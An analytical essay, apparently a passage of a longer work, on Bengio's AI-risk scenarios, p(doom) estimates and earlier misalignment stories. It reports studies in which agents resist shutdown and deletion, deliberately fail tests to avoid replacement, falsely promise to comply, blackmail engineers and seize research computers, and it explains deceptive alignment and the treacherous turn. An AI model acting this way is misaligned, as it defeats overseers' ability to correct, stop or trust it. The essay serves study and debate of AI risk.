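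Concern for the task doesn't fully explain the resistance, however. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would suffer the consequences of a decision. In one pair, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, compared with 5 percent when the score had no such consequence. When agents faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which they resisted and blocked the outcome also fell, from 24 to 12 percent.

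Other results point towards concern for people. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, a case where an engineer might also hesitate. Describing the agent as less valuable than its alternatives made no significant difference, although an agent whose only goal was to finish the work should have been more willing to be replaced by something better.

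Some models also act to prevent other models from being shut down, according to University of California researchers cited in Fortune (2026). The researchers suggested that the models may have learned this from human concern for friends and strangers. Imitation explains this behaviour better than instrumental convergence, which explains it poorly unless the protected model is useful to the one protecting it.

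A model's size or brand is a poor guide to how often it resists. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, rates ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, but Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61 percent of runs, even though it belongs to the line of models that never fail Anthropic's blackmail test. Haiku mostly delayed, and often handed the decision back to the person, which can be sensible. More worryingly, in 35 percent of resistance cases across all models, the agent promised to take the necessary step and never took it, so someone who read only the conversation would have thought it had agreed.

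### How Bengio describes the experiments

Bengio began to cite such results soon after they appeared. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that researchers had observed deception and self-preservation for a while, especially since the previous December. *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when he launched LawZero in June, he described two cases as "early warning signs". In one, Claude 4 had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. In the other, a different model had secretly embedded its code in a system for the same reason.

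Both cases happened as he described them, but in tests that strongly encouraged the behaviour. The blackmail scenario gave the model almost no alternative to blackmail except accepting its replacement, and in the other case the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The cases can reasonably be called "warning signs" of what a model can do under pressure, but they don't show how models usually behave.

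In October 2025 Bengio made a stronger claim, quoted in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said that in "some circumstances" an AI that must choose between its own preservation and a person's death "might choose the death of the human to preserve their goals". This fits the test with the emergency alerts, though he didn't mention that the person was fictional. He also equated an AI's preservation with "the goals that it was given", which treats survival as a means to something else. That describes the maths test better than it describes the agents that failed a knowledge test to escape deletion.

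By the end of the year he was more careful. "Frontier AI models already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings today," he says in Landymore's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*. He used this to argue against giving AI systems legal rights, because such rights might prevent people from shutting them down.

The evidence supports that sentence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to show this responsibly for the most dangerous behaviour, because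 a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous. The 2026 tests, which come closer to ordinary work, found some resistance, but less than in the blackmail scenario.

### Pulling the plug

An AI that resists shutdown is a catastrophe only if people can't shut it down anyway. When the sceptic in the FAQ proposes simply unplugging a dangerous AI, Bengio cites factors from an overview by Oliver Sourbut that could make this difficult:

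- The AI may gain power faster than people can react.
- People may not notice that it is gaining power.
- Copies of it may be running elsewhere.
- It may spread by itself, or release something that does, such as a computer virus or a pathogen, which would continue after the AI had stopped.
- People may depend on its services and oppose the shutdown.

LeCun answered in 2019 that even the most intelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack. This argument is strong for a single leading model that needs a data centre, because such a model is hard to hide, but it is weaker for smaller models. Anthropic reports experiments suggesting that some may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. A model that fits in an oven is much less capable than the leading ones, but it could still be troublesome to remove.

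People can come to depend on an AI even if it isn't clever. If a hospital had handed its prescription checks to an AI, as the bank described above did with its loans, switching the AI off would endanger patients that night, and the doctors would reasonably object.

An agent can also be too easy to switch off. Biyani and colleagues hid forged stop requests in files that agents read while working, and gave the agents no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, so anyone able to plant a file could have stopped it. Claude Fable 5 obeyed only one, but without a way to check signatures it also ignored 23 percent of genuine requests on the same set of tasks. When it could check signatures, it ignored none of them. Developers can therefore reduce one form of resistance by letting agents verify who is asking.

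Most of these experiments asked an agent to cooperate in its own shutdown, which a well-designed system shouldn't require. A company can cut the power or end the program from another computer, whatever the agent replies, as long as the agent can't take control of that computer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took full control of a group of the company's research computers, and they would also have controlled any off switch installed on one of them.

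## Putting probabilities on the scenarios

A harmful goal leads to catastrophe only if someone builds an AI capable of pursuing it and nobody stops that AI in time. In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio uses a poll to ask readers how likely each of these conditions is. He aims the poll at AI and policy experts but invites everyone to take it, once before reading his arguments and once after.

### The four statements

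- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if the AI achieved it.
- C: someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation or harmful subgoals of its own.
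- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

The probabilities of B and C assume that A is true, and the probability of D assumes A and at least one of B and C. All four also assume that governments make no relevant changes to regulation. So the result estimates the danger if governments do nothing, and someone who expects them to act can accept a high number without expecting a catastrophe. Bengio combines the four probabilities like this:

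risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The product (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that neither B nor C happens, so the middle factor is the chance that at least one of them does. Suppose a reader assigns 50 percent to A, 30 percent to B, 40 percent to C and 70 percent to D. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for at least one. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.58 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.087, or 8.7 percent.

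The table shows the risk if the reader changes one answer and keeps the other three:

| Answer changed | Risk if it is 10% | Risk if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7% | 15.7% |
| B | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| C | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| D | 26.1% | 2.9% |

A and D matter most because each multiplies the whole result. B and C matter less because only one of them needs to hold, so a reader who is sure that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal still gets 6 percent from C alone.

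It is hard to be sure of that, though. B requires only that someone gives the instruction, so a prank like Chaos-GPT would be enough if the AI were superhuman. With B at 100 percent, the example gives 15 percent whatever probability the reader assigns to C.

Bengio's formula is exact only if B and C are independent. They probably aren't, since both become more likely when many reckless people have access. With the answers above, the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 40 percent, if B never happens without C, to 70 percent, if they never happen together. The risk would then be between 6 and 10.5 percent, so the error from assuming independence is small compared with the uncertainty about A and D.

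### Restricting access by a factor of 1,000

Bengio shows no calculation for his claim, mentioned above, that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much, but it is easy to test. Suppose N people can use a dangerous AI and each has the same independent chance p of triggering B or C. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Cutting N from 10,000 to 10 has these effects:

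| Chance per user | 10,000 users | 10 users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 995-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 630-fold |
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 9.6% | 10-fold |

Bengio is right if the total risk starts out small or moderate. In the worked example, 10,000 independent users with a combined chance of 58 percent would each have a chance of about 1 in 11,500. Cutting them to 10 would reduce the overall risk from 8.7 to 0.013 percent, about 670-fold. When each user is very dangerous, most of the restriction has little effect. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering the event, even 1,000 users are almost certain to include someone who does, so cutting the number from 10,000 to 1,000 barely reduces the risk.

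This assumes that users are independent and equally dangerous. A licensing system would try to keep the most trustworthy people, so it could work better than the formula predicts. But engineers' mistakes are less independent than crimes. If the standard way of training an AI makes it misaligned, every group that uses the method gets the same flaw, however few groups there are. If a restriction almost eliminates B but leaves C at 40 percent for this reason, the risk falls only from 8.7 to 6 percent. Bengio's claim therefore fits malicious people much better than misaligned AI.

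### Averaging the answers

Since nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio suggests polling experts, calculating the risk from each set of answers and averaging the results. Averaging the answers first would give a different number. For example, suppose two experts agree on 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B:

| | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks alignment is easy | 10% | 95% | 0.9% |
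| Expert who thinks alignment is hard | 70% | 45% | 21.7% |
| Average of the two risks | | | 11.3% |
| Risk from the averaged answers | 40% | 70% | 8.7% |

The last figure is too low because it leaves out a connection between C and D. If alignment is hard, misaligned AI is more likely, and people are less likely to have trustworthy AI to defend them.

Bengio's method is therefore the right one, but a mean depends heavily on the most worried people in the group. Nearly all of the 11.3 percent comes from one expert. The same thing happens in real surveys. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power within 100 years. More than 2,700 researchers took part, according to Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. The mean answer was 14.4 percent,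 but the median was 5 percent.

Bengio also gave his poll to AI researchers he consulted. He writes that their answers suggested the missing pieces of superhuman AI might be found within a decade, but he gives no figures. In July 2023, he told Australia's ABC that his own estimate for a catastrophic outcome was "around, like, 20 per cent". He started from a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. If he used the formula from his FAQ, he must have given the defences a 20 to 60 percent chance of working.

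### Bengio's timelines and statement A

The FAQ gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, where Bengio had previously expected 20 to 100. His August essay gives the same range for human-level AI, with 90 percent confidence. He doesn't explain the change in confidence, but using one range for both kinds of AI fits his view, since he expects the advantages of digital hardware to make human-level AI superhuman automatically.

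The range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043, and the deadline for A is June 2033. If every year in the range is equally likely, A has about a one in three chance, ignoring its condition about cost. If progress is as likely to take half the expected time as twice as long, the midpoint of the range is 10 years, which is the deadline for A, so the chance is one in two. That agrees with what Bengio told the ABC.

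In 2019 LeCun thought the debate was premature. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as saying that, until there was some hint of a design for autonomous AI with non-trivial intelligence, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The agents of 2026 are such a design, so that reason for delaying the debate no longer applies.

By late 2026 the part of A about ability was close to true, given the mathematical and programming results described above. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman describes the models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and A doesn't require them to match people at everything.

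The cost is further from what A requires, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But if the cost of a given level of ability halved every year, a model that cost 300 million dollars to train in 2026 would cost 2.3 million in 2033, which a midsize company could afford. Such a company can already run a published model without training one. Someone who put A at 50 percent in 2023 should therefore put it higher now. Raising A to 90 percent in the worked example raises the risk to 15.7 percent.

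### A longer chain of steps

Two years before the FAQ, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made a similar estimate with more steps. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered what might happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
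| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
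| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

These numbers don't account for people who want a catastrophe, so none corresponds to Bengio's B. The fifth premise corresponds to D. Carlsmith gave humanity a 60 percent chance of stopping AI systems that were already doing enormous damage, compared with 70 percent in the worked example.

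Carlsmith warns that dividing an argument into steps can distort the answer. People hesitate to write 99 percent, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Ten steps at 99 percent each multiply to 90 percent, but ten at 90 percent multiply to only 35 percent. People also struggle to predict how much they would revise their estimates for later steps if the earlier ones had come true. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen in ways the premises don't cover. Bengio's formula also gives a lower bound, since it leaves out the case where only the richest companies can afford a superhuman AI.

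Using fewer steps has its own problem, because one number may cover several requirements. D, for example, requires people to notice a rogue AI, agree to act and then succeed in stopping it. If each of these has a 90 percent chance, D is only 73 percent. D also has to cover every attempt, and defences that stop 99 percent of attacks have only a 37 percent chance of stopping all of 100 independent attacks.

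### Whether the defences would hold

Bengio's May essay says little about defence. Some readers objected that by the time anyone could build a rogue AI, many other people would have AI of similar strength, so it would face stronger opposition than humanity could offer in 2023. LeCun had argued similarly in 2019, when he suggested that people could build a specialised AI to disable a dangerous one. In D, "existing defensive measures" could mean either the defences of 2023 or whatever defences people have when the rogue AI appears.

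Even with strong AI on their side, defenders might lose for several reasons:

- Nobody may know how to build a superhuman AI that people can trust with their defence.
- Attacking may be easier than defending. Someone who releases a pathogen needs one that works, while the defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get the vaccine to billions of people.
- Careful developers may wait until they can show that their AI is safe, while careless ones go ahead.
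- A sudden advance may put one group far ahead of everyone else.

In the FAQ, Bengio says he is most concerned about a sudden advance. He imagines someone finding a better algorithm and running it with the huge amounts of data and computing power that companies already have. The result might be far more intelligent than any other AI, and its owners would have "something like dynamite in their hands". He thinks society has a chance to adapt if AI improves slowly.

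A lead matters more when progress is faster. A group three months ahead of its rivals would have an AI about 1.4 times as capable as theirs if the ability of AI systems doubled every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month. Carlsmith also expects rapid progress to make short leads more valuable, and to give people less time to learn from failures.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about what people could learn with enough time. He thinks AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people could contain these failures even as they grew more severe. Frightened governments might then pass laws and sign agreements that had seemed out of the question. He points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans.

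The response to the Hugging Face attack fits this pattern so far, since the attack led to stricter tests at OpenAI and calls for new rules. This is weak evidence for D, however, because those agents were trying to pass a test. Carlsmith notes that a more capable AI with long-term goals might behave well for years, until it judged that seizing power was worth the risk of being caught.

### A network of defensive laboratories

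Bengio would like people to build better defences before they need them. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he calls this a "plan B" in case regulation fails. He explains in the *Journal of Democracy* that it might fail because some countries may have weak rules, companies and armies may neglect safety in order to compete, and criminals will ignore the law. Existing computer security is designed to stop human attackers, and he imagines millions of viruses coordinated in ways that no human team could manage. He thinks it makes sense to use help that is smarter than people against an enemy that is too.

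He proposes that a group of democracies set up research laboratories to develop this defensive AI:

- Governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent non-profit organisations with a single mission.
- An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and work with a global body such as the United Nations.
- The laboratories would share discoveries with each other but keep their defensive methods secret, because a rogue AI could read anything on the internet.
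- Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance.
- Universities and companies would receive any safe and useful applications, for example in medicine.

Bengio rejects a for-profit version of his network because investors would push for a larger market share, and a company would keep its best discoveries to itself. If that company then lost control of its AI, nobody else would have an AI strong enough to stop it. In his network, the other laboratories would have AI at least as capable as the rogue. The same arrangement would protect the world if one of the democracies became a dictatorship.

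More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. If each of five laboratories has an independent 2 percent chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6 percent. If a rogue AI from a single isolated laboratory would meet no resistance, the network is safer than that laboratory only if the other four would stop a rogue AI more than 79 percent of the time. They might, but they share their methods, so their own AI systems could have the same flaw.

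Bengio expects the defenders to stay ahead because he thinks rogue AIs will probably be based on published research. That assumption is reasonable for terrorists but poor for leading companies such as OpenAI, whose unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

The plan also depends on solving the problem it is meant to guard against, because a defender could itself become the rogue as long as nobody can guarantee that an AI stays aligned. LawZero resembles one of the proposed laboratories, but it is a single organisation. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still argues for the international part of the plan, saying that countries should manage the most powerful AI as a global public good.

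### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In September 2026 these estimates reached a much wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction and often put the risk of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom), at 10 or 20 percent.

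Probabilities of "doom" are hard to compare because people mean different things by the word. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. Bengio avoids some of this confusion in his poll by stating the events and assumptions. But he doesn't say how many deaths make a catastrophe, and he also counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as one.

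In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more basic objection that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers AI research and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the estimates of AI risk as "feelings dressed up as numbers" because forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

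They support this with the results of a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022. Participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, though a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, was 0.38 percent.

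A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because it is weak evidence of accuracy on very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good, except that she never goes below 1 percent. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at one in a hundred. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates run high because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. Carlsmith suspects the same of his own estimate, since most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who share his concern.

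This criticism applies to some of Bengio's statements more than others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress with clearly defined milestones, and A could become such a forecast if someone specified the tasks and the cost. Chaos-GPT and the agents of 2026 provide some evidence about B and C. There is very little evidence about D, because nobody has had to defend against a superhuman AI. The final number is multiplied by D, so it will be imprecise even if the estimates for the other three are precise.

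Bengio largely agrees about the evidence but draws a different conclusion from it. In his August essay he writes that neither mathematical models nor past experience can settle the debate. He recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10 percent chance and thought it conservative to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio agrees that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but he sides with Szilard on taking precautions. Even a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths.

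Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this kind of reasoning that almost any invented number would then justify drastic measures. They think those who want to restrict people's freedom have to justify their estimates to the public. One of their readers answered that someone who can't estimate the risk also can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. This is a fair reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, because that claim needs evidence too.

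They do recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Some of Bengio's proposals meet that standard. A shared system for reporting incidents, for example, costs little and would be useful even if the worst an AI ever did was break into a company's servers. A ban on powerful autonomous systems would cost far more, and whether it is worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

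## How the scenarios compare with earlier stories of misaligned AI

Most of the scenarios in Bengio's 2023 texts involve a capable agent with a goal that doesn't protect people, but they differ in where the goal comes from. A murderer may type it in, a well-meaning user may leave something important out of it, or the agent may adopt its reward as a goal. Any such goal may also give the AI a reason to preserve itself, as Bengio wrote in his December statement.

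### Who is misaligned with whom

In his *Journal of Democracy* article, Bengio sorted harms by whose aims conflict. In fraud, the aims of an AI's operator conflict with society's. In biased software, the AI conflicts with an operator who did not want the bias, and in a loss of control, it conflicts with both the operator and society. The genocidal human in the May essay is also an operator whose aims conflict with society's. Harmful subgoals, seized rewards and resistance to shutdown belong with loss of control when they lead to it. The article is mainly about malicious operators and loss of control.

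The line between biased software and loss of control is less clear than the scheme suggests, because software that discriminates against women also acts against society. The main difference is that a company can withdraw a biased loan program as soon as it notices the bias. To see this, suppose that two parties either share an aim or don't, and that two parties who share it with a third also share it with each other. An operator, an AI and society can then line up in five ways:

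| Who shares the aim | Example |
|---|---|
| All three | An AI translates a letter |
| Operator and AI, but not society | A fraudster's AI writes false invoices |
| Operator and society, but not the AI | Loan software is biased, or an AI resists a shutdown that everyone wants |
| AI and society, but not the operator | A model refuses to help a murderer |
| None of them | An extortionist's AI keeps attacking a hospital that has paid |

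Bengio's scheme doesn't account for a model that refuses to help a murderer, although developers train models to refuse such requests. So obedience to the operator can't be what makes an AI safe. But a model that is allowed to overrule its operator can also be wrong, so somebody has to be able to correct it.

The scheme also misclassifies cases where someone wants AI to replace humanity. Bengio counts intentional loss of control as a conflict between the AI and both the operator and society, but an operator who orders an AI to take over and gets that result has no conflict with it. That case belongs with fraud, as a conflict between the operator and society.

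### How Bengio's list changed

The original version of *AI Scientists*, from 7 May, described subgoals that conflict with what people want as the main danger. Two weeks later, Bengio listed people who want to destroy humanity first, followed by harmful subgoals, AI systems that seize control of their rewards, machines that resemble humans, and selection among competing AI systems. In June he needed events whose probability readers could estimate, so the poll in his FAQ has only two scenarios, in which someone either gives an AI a catastrophic goal or gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.

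In his July testimony, Bengio listed three scenarios: people use AI to do harm, an AI tool causes unintended harm, and people lose control of an AI. The second had not been a separate route before, and adding it let him discuss both biased loan software and a military danger. Weapons operators tend to follow a computer's recommendation even though it may be wrong, so a subtly misaligned system could have grave consequences in a nuclear crisis.

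In July, Bengio also defined loss of control narrowly, as what can happen when an AI's goal includes or implies keeping itself running. He compared this to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and told the senators it was "sound and real computer science". The definition leaves out the climate AI in his May essay, which could release its virus and then not resist being switched off.

By December, Bengio had broadened the account again. He gave three reasons why an AI might have harmful goals: a person orders it to preserve itself, nobody knows how to reliably give an AI desirable goals, or the AI adopts reward as a goal. He added a scenario in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI, and described in more detail how a hostile system might act. It could gain people's trust, form coalitions with humans and other AIs, and insert security flaws into financial systems and autonomous weapons. Human-like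 machines and natural selection no longer appeared as separate routes, though competition also drives the handover of decisions.

Bengio used jailbreaks as evidence for two different routes to rogue AI. In May, he used them to show that malicious people could free a model from its restrictions. In December, he used a jailbreak, a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, to show that developers can't reliably give a model safe goals. Both uses are reasonable, because a failure of alignment can make misuse possible. The malicious and accidental routes are therefore partly the same problem, and better technical methods would help with both.

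Bengio's remedies also changed. In May, he wanted to abolish war and greatly reduce inequality. In December, he asked for a regulator that would require companies to prove a powerful AI safe, as they must with a new drug. The regulator would also have a one-way off switch, in case a developer was unwilling to turn off a profitable system.

### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) told one of the earliest of these stories. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, a checkers program of the time could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. He was particularly worried about speed, because people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished.

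He illustrated this with the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who makes a broom carry water while his master is away. The broom nearly drowns him before the master returns. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. (In Goethe's version, the apprentice also chops the broom in two, and both halves carry water. Wiener leaves this out, although it is the part most like Bengio's fear of an AI that copies itself.)

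Wiener's more practical example is a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagines a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Bengio's cyberwar AI has the same flaw. In both cases, people need to be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is what they really want and, in Wiener's words, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

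In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

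Good describes no harmful goal and no disaster. He began the paper by saying humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though by 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". His argument explains why people may have little time to correct a mistake. Bengio uses it in the FAQ when he says superhuman AI differs from all earlier technology because it could create even smarter versions of itself.

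Nick Bostrom combined a badly chosen goal with this kind of power in a 2003 article, where he imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom meant the story to show that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, however pointless. Unlike Wiener's factory, which stops being dangerous once its owner notices the problem, Bostrom's AI would foresee its owner's objections and prevent them.

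Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* adds deception. He imagines years in which AI causes fewer accidents as it becomes smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. They test a new system in a closed environment, and it behaves well because it understands that good behavior will get it released. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

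Suppose developers think there is a 50 percent chance that their AI has harmful goals, and that a harmless AI always passes their test. If a harmful AI that doesn't pretend to be harmless passes only 5 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of harmful goals to about 5 percent. If a harmful AI pretends well enough to pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 49 percent.

### Goals that nobody chose

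In the stories about bottles and paperclips, the machine pursues the goal its makers wrote down. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues showed in 2019 why it might not. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, they distinguish two problems:

- Outer alignment: does the objective used in training match what people want?
- Inner alignment: does the trained model pursue that objective, or another one that led to the same behaviour during training?

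Their main analogy is evolution, which favours whatever spreads genes but produced people who use contraception. The game-playing agent described above is a simple machine example. Its designers correctly rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the right instead.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe how such a model might start to deceive its trainers, which they call deceptive alignment. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that training will change it if it performs badly, and expect training to end. Suppose a model wants red blocks, its trainers reward it for green ones, and it expects 10 rounds of training followed by 1,000 rounds of use. If it collects red blocks during training, the trainers will change its goal, so it gets at most 10 red blocks. If it collects green blocks until training ends, it can collect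 1,000 red ones afterwards. Bostrom's treacherous turn could therefore arise from ordinary training, which could give the model both its goal and its reason to hide it.

Also in 2019, Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* that an AI catastrophe would probably not be a sudden attack by one brilliant AI. In the first half of his account, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. The police reduce reported crimes instead of crime, and companies increase customers' stated satisfaction instead of helping them. Each result looks like progress, but people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they care about.

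In the second half of Christiano's story, training produces some systems that seek influence, because doing so helps them perform well. They behave helpfully while that serves them and become part of companies, governments and armies. The catastrophe builds slowly for years, but it may end abruptly if a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts society and many automated systems fail together when people can no longer manage without them.

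### What Bengio took over and what he changed

| Story | Source of the goal | Does anyone intend harm? | One AI or many | Speed | Role of deception | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcerer's apprentice and bottle factory (1960) | People leave something out | No | One | Too fast for people to react | None | Check the purpose and understand the machine in time |
| Intelligence explosion (1965) | Not specified | No | A series of ever better machines | Sudden | None | A docile machine that explains how to control it |
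| Paperclips and treacherous turn (2003, 2014) | People choose a bad goal | No | One | Sudden, perhaps after years of good behaviour | Central | Limit the AI's abilities or give it the right values in advance |
| Goals learned by accident (2019) | Training produces it | No | Usually one | Either | Central in the worst case | Better training and ways to inspect what a model has learned |
| Gradual loss of influence (2019) | Measurable targets, and training that favours influence | No | Many | Slow, perhaps with a sudden end | Important in the second half | Technical work on alignment |
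| Bengio's scenarios (2023) | A malicious person, a missing condition, the reward, or competition | Sometimes | One or many | Either | Useful to the AI but not essential | Restricted access, AI without goals, and democratic control |

Most of Bengio's mechanisms come from earlier work, and he doesn't present them as new. His May essay cites Stuart Russell on alignment, Roman Yampolskiy on wireheading, Bostrom on surveillance and Dan Hendrycks on natural selection. It doesn't cite Hubinger or Christiano, and the biggest gap in his account is the absence of their ideas. The AIs he describes mainly misread an instruction or seize a reward. In May he barely considered an AI that understands the instruction, has a good reward, and still ends up with a different goal. He came closer in December, when he said that nobody can verify which goals training puts into a system.

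Bengio departs most clearly from the older stories by beginning with people who intend harm. Bostrom and the others assumed good intentions to show that disaster could happen anyway. Bengio starts with malice because it needs the least theory, since anyone who knows about terrorism can follow the argument. The danger he describes is also harder to eliminate, because someone who solved alignment would prevent the paperclip scenario but would still have to keep the solution from people who wanted to use it for murder.

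If malicious people are the main danger, the obvious response is to let fewer people use powerful AI. In the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio acknowledges that licences and limits on open-source AI could leave a few laboratories with "dangerously excessive power". Democracy is therefore part of his remedy in a way it isn't in the older stories.

Bengio also makes a more unusual argument for democracy, comparing it to Bayesian inference, which weighs all the plausible interpretations of the data. Dictators, he writes, resemble AI systems that settle on a single interpretation. A ruler who thinks an AI is probably safe may act as if it were certainly safe, while a government that listens to several views is more likely to notice that even a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is far too high.

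The comparison makes majority voting look safer than it is. If 60 of 100 legislators think an AI is safe and 40 think it could kill everyone, a simple majority approves it, just as a dictator who shared the majority's opinion would. A majority vote counts opinions without weighing how much is at stake if each is right. Bengio's argument works better for institutions that let a minority block a decision, such as courts, second chambers or a regulator with a high standard of proof.

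Bengio also departs from earlier stories by using corporations as the standard example of misalignment. In his account, the company itself pursues the wrong objective and may harm everyone else, whereas in Wiener's story a machine harms the factory's owner. The corporate example is more familiar to legislators who have never trained a neural network, since they have probably met lobbyists.

Perhaps the most important change is that Bengio treats agency as optional. Wiener saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient, and he compared this wish to slavery: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." A Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, he suggested, must often have ended up controlling his master. Bengio's AI Scientist avoids the contradiction because it has no goals of its own that could conflict with its owner's. Bostrom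 had already discussed AIs that only answer questions, and the May essay cites a 2017 paper on using them safely, but Bengio made this approach the main plan. Inner alignment is a problem for this plan too, since a system trained only to predict might still acquire a goal by accident.

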